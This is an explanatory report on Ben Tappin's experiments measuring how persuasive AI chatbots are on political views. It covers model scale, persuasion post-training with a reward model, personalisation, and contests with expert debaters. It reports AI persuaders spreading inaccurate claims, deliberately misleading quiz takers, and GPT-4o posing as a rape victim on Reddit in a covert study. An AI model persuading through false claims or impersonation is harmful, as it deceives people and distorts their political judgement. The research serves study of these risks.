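# Ben Tappin on the risks of persuasive AI

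## Who Ben Tappin is and what his experiments measure

Ben Tappin is a psychologist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who studies when and why persuasion changes people's minds, and what that means for politics. According to his LSE staff profile, *Dr Ben Tappin*, he is also affiliated with the Human Cooperation Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and holds a fellowship to study political advertising aimed at particular kinds of voter. With a large group of co-authors, he has run some of the biggest experiments so far on whether chatbots can change political opinions. Many researchers and policymakers fear that artificial intelligence will soon sway the public on a scale no human campaign could match, and these experiments provide much of the evidence for judging that fear.

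### From religious belief to party loyalty

Tappin started a PhD in 2015 because he was an atheist with religious friends and wanted to understand the difference, he recalled in an interview, LSE's *Dr Ben Tappin* (2025). The following year Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won the American presidency. Many observers attributed both votes to propaganda and misinformation. Tappin thought it important to find out whether they were right. He felt that the evidence "wasn't super convincing", though he did not claim that propaganda had failed to move voters. By the end of 2016 he was using the methods of his doctorate to study political attitudes instead.

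The study he named as his favourite in that interview tested another common belief. Political psychologists widely assume that party loyalty makes people ignore, or at least discount, arguments against the party line. It is hard to find out whether loyalty causes this, because researchers can't observe the same people both with and without their loyalty. Tappin tried to get round this problem with Adam Berinsky and David Rand of MIT in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023).

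In September 2021 the three surveyed more than 5,000 Americans on 24 policy issues. All had voted for Trump or Joe Biden the year before. Before asking for an opinion, the researchers randomly showed each respondent their own party leader's position, a message arguing for the opposite position, both, or neither. MIT Sloan's press release, *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), gives the example of waterboarding, which Trump had defended in 2017. Some Republicans read a paragraph that cited a Senate report to argue that such techniques rarely produce reliable intelligence, and some of them also saw a line giving Trump's view.

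To test whether loyalty to a leader blocks arguments, the researchers compared how far the argument moved people who had seen their leader's position with how far it moved people who had not. They found no sign that loyalty blocked it. The leaders' positions did move people, often further than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about equally well whether or not people had seen those positions, across issues and demographic groups. People seemed to add the two influences together. Tappin told LSE that he had expected people to be at least somewhat less receptive to the arguments after seeing their leader's position, and that the result surprised him.

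One weakness of the experiment is that participants who weren't shown a leader's position were still Republicans or Democrats, and some surely already knew what Trump thought of waterboarding. The experiment therefore compares party loyalty with a reminder to party loyalty without one. Another weakness, which the researchers pointed out themselves, is that the leaders' positions came without the talking points that partisan media would normally attach to them. Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently reran the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results, which also held up under several extra checks.

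### How the chatbot experiments work

If arguments can persuade even people whose politics point the other way, a machine that can produce unlimited arguments deserves some attention. In a March 2025 study, Tappin, Kobi Hackenburg and four others had 24 language models each write messages of around 200 words on American policy issues. They concluded, in Bocconi University's summary, that bigger models alone would not bring on an "AI persuasion apocalypse". The models in that study could not respond to readers, but in the next study they could converse with people.

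Most of what Tappin has concluded about AI comes from that study. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran on adults in the United Kingdom. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant received a random political issue, rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100, and wrote down their reasons. Most then chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for that position. Afterwards they answered the same questions again. People could stop chatting after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven, which took about nine minutes. The 707 positions came from the left and the right and covered issues such as immigration, taxation and the cost of living.

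A control group answered the same questions without a persuasive conversation, because answers can drift when a researcher asks the same thing twice. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the final average opinion of the people an AI tried to persuade and that of the control group. If the first group averages 60 and the second 50, the effect is 10 points. Everybody may have shifted a little, or a few people a lot, so this does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

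Hackenburg and colleagues give 76,977 participants in their abstract, while some later accounts give about 42,000. Both numbers are right, because the larger one adds up three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) and the same person could join more than one. Going by Prolific accounts, 42,357 different people took part, so LSE's press release, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), was wrong to speak of "almost 77,000 people". The overlap doesn't invalidate the comparisons, since each experiment randomly assigned treatments anew, but the results rest on a smaller share of the public than the larger number suggests. The participants were volunteers rather than a representative sample, although weighting them to match the country by age, sex and education made no real difference to the main results.

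The study was this large so that the researchers could vary many things at once and see which made the AI more persuasive. One was model scale, the amount of computation used in a model's first, general training. The researchers estimated that the largest models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, used tens of thousands of times as much computation in this training as the smallest. These were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable available in May 2025.

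Another was post-training, which is any training after that first stage that shapes how a model behaves. Developers use it to turn a system that only continues text into a helpful assistant, and they mostly keep their methods private. The researchers added their own "persuasion post-training," which aims only to make a model more persuasive. In one version, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

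The other version used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This method requires no change to the chatbot itself, so all of the gain comes from selecting among its replies.

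They also tested personalisation, fitting arguments to a listener's known opinions or characteristics. In the simplest form, they pasted the participant's first rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. More elaborate forms added details such as age, education and political party. Post-training increased persuasion more than scale did, and personalisation helped only slightly. The most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims.

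### What moved people

Conversation beat text on a page. A static message of 200 words from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by a further 2.94. For GPT-4.5 the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation a further 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues put the advantage of conversation at 41% for the first model and 52% for the second. (The 52% follows from the figures beside it. The 41% does not quite, since 2.94 on a base of 6.1 is 48%. Not much hangs on this, because conversation wins clearly either way.)

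The team contacted participants in the first experiment again after a month. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o and who answered again, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, which would be somewhat over three points of a nine-point effect. The remaining effect was well beyond what chance would explain. People who reply to a follow-up survey may differ from those who don't, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

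The researchers also varied the strategy in the model's instructions, choosing at random among eight. Several came from research on human persuaders, including storytelling, "moral reframing" (tying a position to the listener's own values) and "deep canvassing" (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing). Telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. These techniques may be less effective when a machine uses them, if people find AI less empathic, and the researchers note that they tested them only as AI carries them out.

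This fits the party-loyalty experiment fairly well, since in both cases people shifted their views towards the evidence they were shown. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the earlier result when they argue that facts persuade people more than much of political psychology has recognized.

They also measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims an AI makes in a conversation. They had GPT-4o count the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (a correlation of 0.87). Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

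The 0.30 is an association, even though it comes from a randomised experiment, so it doesn't show that ten more facts would add three points. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so they can say that the instruction to use facts caused more persuasion, but not that the extra facts did. A model told to marshal evidence may also write at greater length, sound more confident, or organise its case better, and any of these could explain some of the effect. The 0.30 is the slope of a line through the averages for each strategy, and each average reflects everything the strategy changed, including the number of facts.

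The study's other results allow a rough check on how much the claims alone can explain. In open-source models, which the team could retrain, the reward model raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points a claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those points, so something else must have supplied the rest, perhaps better-chosen facts or better phrasing. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among the models that developers had post-trained, and they call it a key mechanism. That is plausible, but a proper test would vary only the number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Tappin co-authored, came somewhat closer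 to such a test. It capped the length and speed of an AI's replies, which limits how many facts the AI can deliver but changes other things too.

### Whose views these are

The *Science* paper has ten authors, five of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Tappin and Hackenburg contributed equally. Both helped to design the experiments and analyse the data, and they wrote the first draft together. Hackenburg and two other colleagues trained the models. Tappin clearly contributed substantially to the paper's warnings about who could exploit persuasive AI and its reasons why the technology's influence may stay limited outside the laboratory. These are still joint positions, and nobody can tell from the text which sentences he would have written alone. He is fourth of eight authors on the 2026 follow-up, so its conclusions are weaker evidence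 of his personal opinions.

Tappin's own statements are shorter and more guarded. In the February 2025 interview with LSE, ten months before the *Science* paper appeared, he called the persuasiveness of advanced AI a big open question for his field. He said "many people" worry that AI could become superhumanly persuasive, and he described the possible political consequences, but he did not predict that this would happen. He thought a comprehensive answer was "a ways off". In December 2025 he told LSE that he wanted policymakers and the public to be "clear-eyed about both its potential and its limitations".

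Tappin's social media posts are slightly more skeptical. On Bluesky, he recommended a long paper on AI and election outcomes, and took from it the advice to stay "alive to, but healthily skeptical of" the possibility of large effects. He has also published an analysis of persuasion on digital media in his Substack newsletter. Much of his Bluesky feed consists of reposts of other people's announcements, including several about AI and politics, which are poor evidence of his own views.

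## Which actors gain most from persuasive AI

In the February 2025 interview with LSE, Tappin worried that if AI became persuasive enough to sway the public on a scale never seen before, whoever controlled the most capable models "could have a large political advantage". That might compound the influence of wealth in politics, help those already in power entrench themselves, or strengthen foreign interference.

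The worry that persuasive AI will mainly benefit a few actors assumes that the most capable models are also the most persuasive, and that few people can get anything as good. In their *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues tested both assumptions experimentally. If persuasiveness rises quickly with model scale, those who own or can access the largest models gain most. If cheap post-training can make a small model just as persuasive, perhaps one that runs on a laptop, many more people could benefit, including fraudsters and anyone running fake accounts for a foreign government. The two dangers call for different responses, since a regulator can monitor a few large companies far more easily than everyone who can run a small model.

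### Size against training

Across 17 models, the researchers found that each tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). They estimated a baseline of 10.6 points for the largest models of the time. Extending the trend, they predicted that ten times more computation would add 1.59 points to that baseline and a hundred times more would add 3.19.

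They then compared two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, the two have the same scale and differ only in post-training. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. OpenAI apparently gained more from a change in post-training than the line predicts from a hundredfold increase in scale.

Comparisons between companies fit this too. By outside estimates, xAI used about twelve times as much computation to train Grok-3 as OpenAI used for GPT-4o, so the trend line would put Grok-3 about 1.7 points ahead. But Grok-3 scored 9.05 points, while the newer GPT-4o scored 11.76. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, a tenfold increase in scale was associated with only 0.32 more points. That estimate is very imprecise (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so the effect of scale among these models could still be as large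 as the main estimate.

The 1.59 figure is problematic because it pools these commercial models with open ones that the team had trained itself. A cleaner test uses only the open models, which all received the same post-training. Among those, each tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 3.66 points, slightly more than the GPT-4o gap. So whether post-training beat a hundredfold increase depends on which estimate is used, and both have to be extrapolated well beyond the data. Post-training beat a tenfold increase on either estimate. For a company, better post-training would also almost certainly be cheaper than using a hundred times more computation.

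The team already had reason to doubt that larger models would be much more persuasive. In the earlier experiment with short written messages, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) persuaded people about as well as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion (*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 2025).

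They offered an explanation in the preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). They scored every message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. This "task completion" score was the only feature they measured that reliably predicted persuasiveness, and once they adjusted for it, model size made no detectable difference. The biggest models already had perfect scores, so making them bigger could not raise their scores further. They presented this explanation as tentative because they had not randomly assigned either size or task completion. Holding a conversation is also harder for a model than writing 200 coherent words, which may be why greater scale still increased persuasiveness in the later study.

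### Making a small model persuasive

If training can matter as much as size, who gains most from persuasive AI depends partly on who can afford the training. Hackenburg and colleagues tried both kinds of persuasion post-training on a small and a large version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model. Teaching the models to imitate successful conversations made no reliable difference to persuasion (0.26 points). Using a reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, an improvement of about a third.

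On frontier models the reward model did much less. It added nothing in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. The paper's suggested explanation is that frontier models produce more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. The abstract's figure of "as much as 51%" for gains from post-training is the best case, not the typical gain.

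With the reward model choosing its replies, the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is the most important result for small groups, because that version of GPT-4o took roughly fifty times as much computation to train. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small models can match "massive, proprietary AI systems". This slightly overstates the result, since the August 2024 version was the least persuasive of the four commercial models in the third experiment, and OpenAI's own update was already 3.50 points more persuasive.

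The small model also relied on a large one, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on conversation records. Few extremist groups could collect such records. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share them, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models, as Hackenburg and colleagues explain in the 2026 follow-up. A small group may therefore be limited more by a lack of data on what changes minds than by a lack of computing power.

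However, the authors think they underestimated what a reward model can do. Their model selected only from replies written under the same persuasion strategy, and a wider choice would probably have worked better.

### Concentrated power and scattered power

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that powerful actors with privileged access to the best post-training could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion, and so concentrate their power further. They also concluded that groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems outside the safeguards that developers place on their own models, and use them to spread radical ideologies or stir up unrest abroad. LSE's press release quoted both conclusions as the researchers' joint view, and Tappin's own comment in the release did not favour either one.

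The conclusions are mostly about different kinds of harm, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone who wants to draw a few hundred people into a violent movement needs a chatbot that is persuasive enough, and it matters little to them that OpenAI has a better one. A party in a close election needs to out-persuade its opponent, so a lead of a few points could matter a lot. Cheap methods of making AI persuasive can make violent recruitment more likely, while secret methods could still give one party an advantage in an election.

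The findings conflict only on how long a lead lasts. The reward model helped weak models far more than strong ones, so the gap would shrink if everyone used it. But the newer GPT-4o shows how a developer could widen the gap again.

The argument for concentration has a weakness, however. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, or whether the company was trying to make the model more persuasive. The 3.50-point gain may have been a side effect of making the assistant more talkative. OpenAI also sold the newer version to the public, so its customers got the extra persuasiveness too. For privileged access to concentrate power, a developer would have to know which methods persuade and keep the resulting model for itself or a few favoured clients.

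In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could concentrate influence even without a secret technique. Even if both sides in a political contest can use the best models, the companies that supply those models still decide which positions they will argue for. The companies could use that control to tilt the contest, which would give them the influence. This seems the stronger case for concentration, although it concerns what companies could do, which the experiments did not test.

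According to the same paper, large corporations, campaigns and states could use AI to replace the professional persuaders they now employ for text-based campaigns. If the technology is cheap, small charities and grassroots activists could use it to compete with richer rivals. The paper does not predict which effect will be stronger.

One weakness in the argument for scattered power is its assumption that small groups have safeguards to get round. When Tappin and his colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus for persuasive political messages in 2024, both models complied fully, so a propagandist had little to bypass. The researchers seem aware of this, since they write in the *Science* paper that safeguards "may" constrain the largest models "now or in the future". The tighter those restrictions become, the more useful an unrestricted small model is to someone who can't get help elsewhere.

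All of the evidence on scale and post-training comes from models available by May 2025. The follow-up used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it compared AI with human persuaders. It did not compare the effects of scale and post-training again, so their relative importance may be different in the models that companies sell now.

Persuasion may also work differently when the goal is action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), on which Tappin is the last of five authors, the researchers tried to get people to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, they found no correlation between how much a combination raised support for a petition and how many extra people it got to sign (r = 0.05). A second experiment compared eight strategies. All eight worked, with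 effects between 16.2 and 23.7 points, but arguing the issue with facts, the best approach for changing opinions in earlier work, produced the fewest signatures.

An actor whose model is best at changing opinions might therefore have no special advantage in getting people to act. The effects on signing were also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which seems to favour organisations with an existing following, whatever model they use.

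### The loss of accuracy

Actors who make a chatbot as persuasive as possible are also likely to make it less truthful, even if they don't mean to. In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checker whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. The update that made GPT-4o 3.50 points more persuasive also cut its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Telling the newer version to use facts and evidence lowered that share from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

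Paying for a bigger or newer model did not ensure more accurate claims. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. That was about the same share as for the small Llama and 13 percentage points higher than for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive AI would be if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions, personalisation and post-training. They used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, using data that excluded those conversations, then measured the actual effect of the 500 it ranked highest. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points.

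These 500 conversations averaged 22.5 checkable claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The 15.9 figure reflects only the combinations that the team tested, so someone with newer models or a better reward model might exceed it.

The researchers think that instructing a model to pile up claims made it both more persuasive and less accurate, and that the inaccuracy itself did not add to the persuasion. When they told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary fact-based instruction but was no more persuasive (the estimate was 0.73 points lower, within the range of chance). When they compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims did not persuade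 better. A model asked for ever more facts may run out of good ones, though the team did not test that.

The first piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. We can't infer much from that about a chatbot that lies freely. The 2026 follow-up, in which accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, supports the by-product account better. But people didn't hold inaccurate claims against the persuader either. How many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05).

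An unscrupulous actor may gain little from deliberate lying, but loses little by not checking whether its claims are true. A scrupulous actor has to check them, with little reward from the audience. It seems possible to make models more accurate without making them less persuasive, since training on successful conversations made the Llama models nearly 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. In the follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the models.

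### What testing did for rich campaigns

Political campaigns have for years used experiments to find persuasive messages, and Tappin has helped to study who benefits. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), on which Tappin is the fourth of eight authors, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run through a company called Swayable. The experiments tested 617 advertisements by 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020 on more than 500,000 people.

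Advertisements had small effects that varied considerably. In the 2018 races, the average advertisement moved people's immediate voting intention by 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 between advertisements. (The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this from the 1.5 in the article's text, without changing the conclusions.) In 2020 the effects were smaller, but an advertisement could still easily be 50% more persuasive than average.

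Nobody could reliably predict which advertisements would work. The researchers checked whether advertisements did better when they were negative, stirred up anger or enthusiasm, offered new facts or used ordinary people as speakers. What worked in one set of races often failed in another, so a campaign that wanted the best advertisement had to test several.

The researchers used simulations to show that testing advertisements favours richer campaigns. They assumed that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200 spent, that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that testing costs $2.50 per respondent. Testing gained a campaign with $1 million 1,581 votes, about 32% more than it would have won with untested advertising. It gained a campaign with $5 million 15,197 votes, about 61% more. The richer campaign could afford to make and test more advertisements, and then to show the best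 one to more people.

The numbers depend on the assumption that if one advertisement beats another by half in a survey, it will do so on election day too. Researchers have hardly been able to check this. Four of the authors declared a financial interest in Swayable, and Hewitt and Tappin declared that they had founded an organisation that conducts opinion research. Whatever the exact figures, finding a better message is worth more to a campaign that can show it to more voters.

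Using a reward model is similar to testing advertisements, but another draft reply costs almost nothing, while another advertisement costs thousands of dollars. The team's reward model also learned from conversations on about 700 issues, so its owner doesn't have to pay for a new experiment on each one. Both differences should help poorer campaigns, but they would still have to find people willing to talk to the chatbot, and a rich campaign can spend more on that.

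## Whether AI persuasion is superhuman

"Superhuman" persuasion can mean that AI persuades better than ordinary people, that it persuades better than the best human persuaders, or, most alarmingly, that it could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, whatever they believed before. Tappin's experiments support the first claim and, for text conversations, the second. They don't support the third, and several results count against it.

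People who call AI persuasion "superhuman" don't always say which claim they mean. In *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, a talk at Cambridge, Hackenburg (2026) used "superhuman persuasion" for contests with experts. Some press coverage of the *Science* paper in December 2025 said AI had fallen far short of superhuman persuasion. Yet in the paper itself, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that AI "could exceed the persuasiveness of even elite human persuaders", because no person can produce so much information so quickly. These statements are compatible. The most persuasive settings in that study moved opinion by about 16 points out of 100, which is far from mind control but may be more than a human could manage in a short chat.

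### Reasons, deception and pressure

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay he wrote alone in mid-2026, Tappin argued that fears about misinformation concern how chatbots persuade people, not how much. In his view, a chatbot that made voters switch parties by using accurate evidence and reasonable arguments is "not obviously harmful". He called this a high bar that chatbots often fail to meet, but pointed out that political advertising usually fails to meet it too.

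Deception gives a listener false reasons, while pressure works without reasons, for example through threats, flattery or emotional dependence on the persuader. An AI could out-argue every human without deception or pressure, and one that argues badly could still do harm by lying. Nearly all of Tappin's evidence concerns argument, often with some false claims mixed in. His experiments did not test threats or long manipulative relationships, so they can't show how well those would work.

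The distinction matters in law. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "manipulative or deceptive techniques" to bring about significantly harmful decisions that people would not otherwise have made. As far as Tappin could tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". It could mean with no AI at all, with a different version of the same AI, or with whatever arguments people would have met elsewhere. The choice could be expensive for companies, which face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

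### Why overpowering persuasion looks unlikely

To persuade almost anyone, a machine would probably have to find the argument that works on each person. The personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues tried in the *Science* study added an average of only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no form of it added more than one point in any experiment. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues introduced their findings with "Contrary to popular concerns", but they dropped the phrase from the published abstract.

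Tappin had already studied the question with ordinary political advertisements. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested microtargeting, the use of data about voters to choose the message each of them sees. According to MIT News' announcement, *Study*, more than 23,000 people took part in the first stage. Some read only basic information about a policy, and others watched one of many video advertisements for it. The two policies were universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act, a 2021 immigration bill. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. In the second stage, more than 5,000 people saw the advertisement the model picked for them, the one that had done best overall, a random one, or none.

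Targeting people by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using as many as four characteristics added nothing. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. "It's clearly not mind control," said co-author David Rand.

A gain of 70% is much larger than 0.43 points on 8.5, which is about 5%. The difference may be partly because a video can't adapt to its viewer, while a chatbot responds to what a person writes even when nobody has supplied their details. The percentages also have different bases. A single advertisement usually moves people much less than a conversation does, so a large percentage gain can amount to very few points.

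Other researchers disagree about how much tailoring helps when AI writes the message. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals had no advantage over its best untargeted message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no evidence that customised messages were more persuasive than a generic one.

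On the other side, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found across four studies that advertisements were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities. They called the effects "rather small" but estimated that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. That estimate is based on people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, not on changes in their opinions. Warnings may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that targeted messages remained more persuasive even when a pop-up alerted people to them. The estimated effect of tailoring could matter in a close election, but it is very far from overpowering.

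There is a reasonable argument that overpowering persuasion must be possible. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders have had astonishing success with some listeners. None of them persuades everybody, but an AI that could imitate whichever one suits each listener might persuade nearly everybody. The argument depends on people differing greatly in what persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues took the small gain from personalisation as support for theories in which those differences are small. Their result counts against the argument, though nine minutes of persuasion about taxation is a poor test of what a cult leader does over several years.

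Psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which did worse than facts in the *Science* study, didn't get round people's judgement either. AI may just be bad at them, but in the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the human persuaders which approach they had relied on. Conversations that leaned on stories, values or sympathetic questions were no more persuasive than those that leaned on facts. (The persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison isn't a randomised one.)

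The *Science* paper also cites theories that human persuadability has "hard psychological limits". The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, among others, argue that people are good at checking what others tell them and much less gullible than most people think. The study did not measure such a limit, and its results don't show one, since larger models were still more persuasive when post-training was the same. If a limit exists, it may be well above the level of persuasion the researchers reached.

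Experiments that follow ethical rules may also understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, cites a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o pose as, for example, a rape victim or a trauma counsellor while arguing with people on Reddit. By Linch's account, it ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The experiment had no comparison group of honest chatbots, so it can't show how much the lies contributed.

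### AI against ordinary people

There is fairly strong evidence that AI can out-persuade ordinary people, even those with money at stake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who could earn bonuses for success. Philipp Schoenegger was the first author of an earlier version. Tappin is thirtieth of forty authors, so the paper is weak evidence of his views.

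The researchers recruited 1,242 people online and had 888 of them take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone, while the rest chatted with a human persuader or with Claude. The persuader had to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers could win bonuses for accuracy, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

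Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's advantage was clearest when the persuaders tried to deceive participants into choosing wrong answers, where Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and the humans 35.4%. For right answers, Claude succeeded 88.6% of the time and the humans 85.1%, but once the researchers left out the easiest questions, that gap could have been due to chance.

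The 45.7% includes mistakes that people would have made anyway, since those who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Misleading advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by misleading advice from humans. People who received Claude's misleading advice still got more than half of the answers right, even though the rules forbade looking anything up.

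Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, while the humans' success rate stayed level. Liu and colleagues suggest that people became less compliant as they saw that the AI was unreliable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human persuaders had the same task of misleading people and kept their influence. Whatever the cause, influence that weakens over ten questions doesn't look like an ability to overpower people.

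### AI against experts

In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much stronger persuaders than amateur volunteers with a bonus to win. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Besides random volunteers, the human persuaders included 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, 56 debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the first three experiments, persuaders argued by text about one of ten British policy questions, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human.

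Across the first two experiments, AI had a persuasive effect of 13.9 points, 6.0 more than the debaters. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI was still more persuasive, by 4.1 points. In the same experiment, the researchers limited some AI replies to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, and the limited AI only tied with the coached debaters.

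| Persuader | Words per message | Average delay | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

Message for message, coached debaters were about as persuasive as AI. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. Coaching may have narrowed the gap by about two points, but the two results come from separate experiments, so coaching may not account for all of that change.

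Liu and colleagues had suggested instead that AI succeeded because it expressed more conviction. The expert study doesn't support this, since AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead. Both explanations could still be right in their own settings, because sounding certain may help more in a quiz with right answers than in an argument about policy.

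Some of the humans' disadvantage came from the chat interface. Fifty-four words every 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, roughly a quarter the speed of ordinary speech. The debaters couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the listener had replied. Face to face they could make their points faster, and an AI speaking aloud would have to slow down. The researchers accept that people might do better or worse in speech, and they cite recent work in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive.

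Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. The 19 in the third experiment had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over a control group. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, increased them by 21.3 pence. That is more than three times as much, though the June version of the paper gave the advantage as "nearly 3x".

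The exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). Linch's objection that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations seems fair. Opinions had also mostly drifted back five to ten months after the policy conversations, with AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

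It is harder to say whether AI beats the best human persuaders. The researchers estimated that persuasiveness varied little between individuals in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which would put nobody above the AI. But they had to borrow that figure for the debaters, because their model detected no variation among them. Each debater had about 18 conversations, so an exceptional debater would have been hard to spot. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the listener already trusts.

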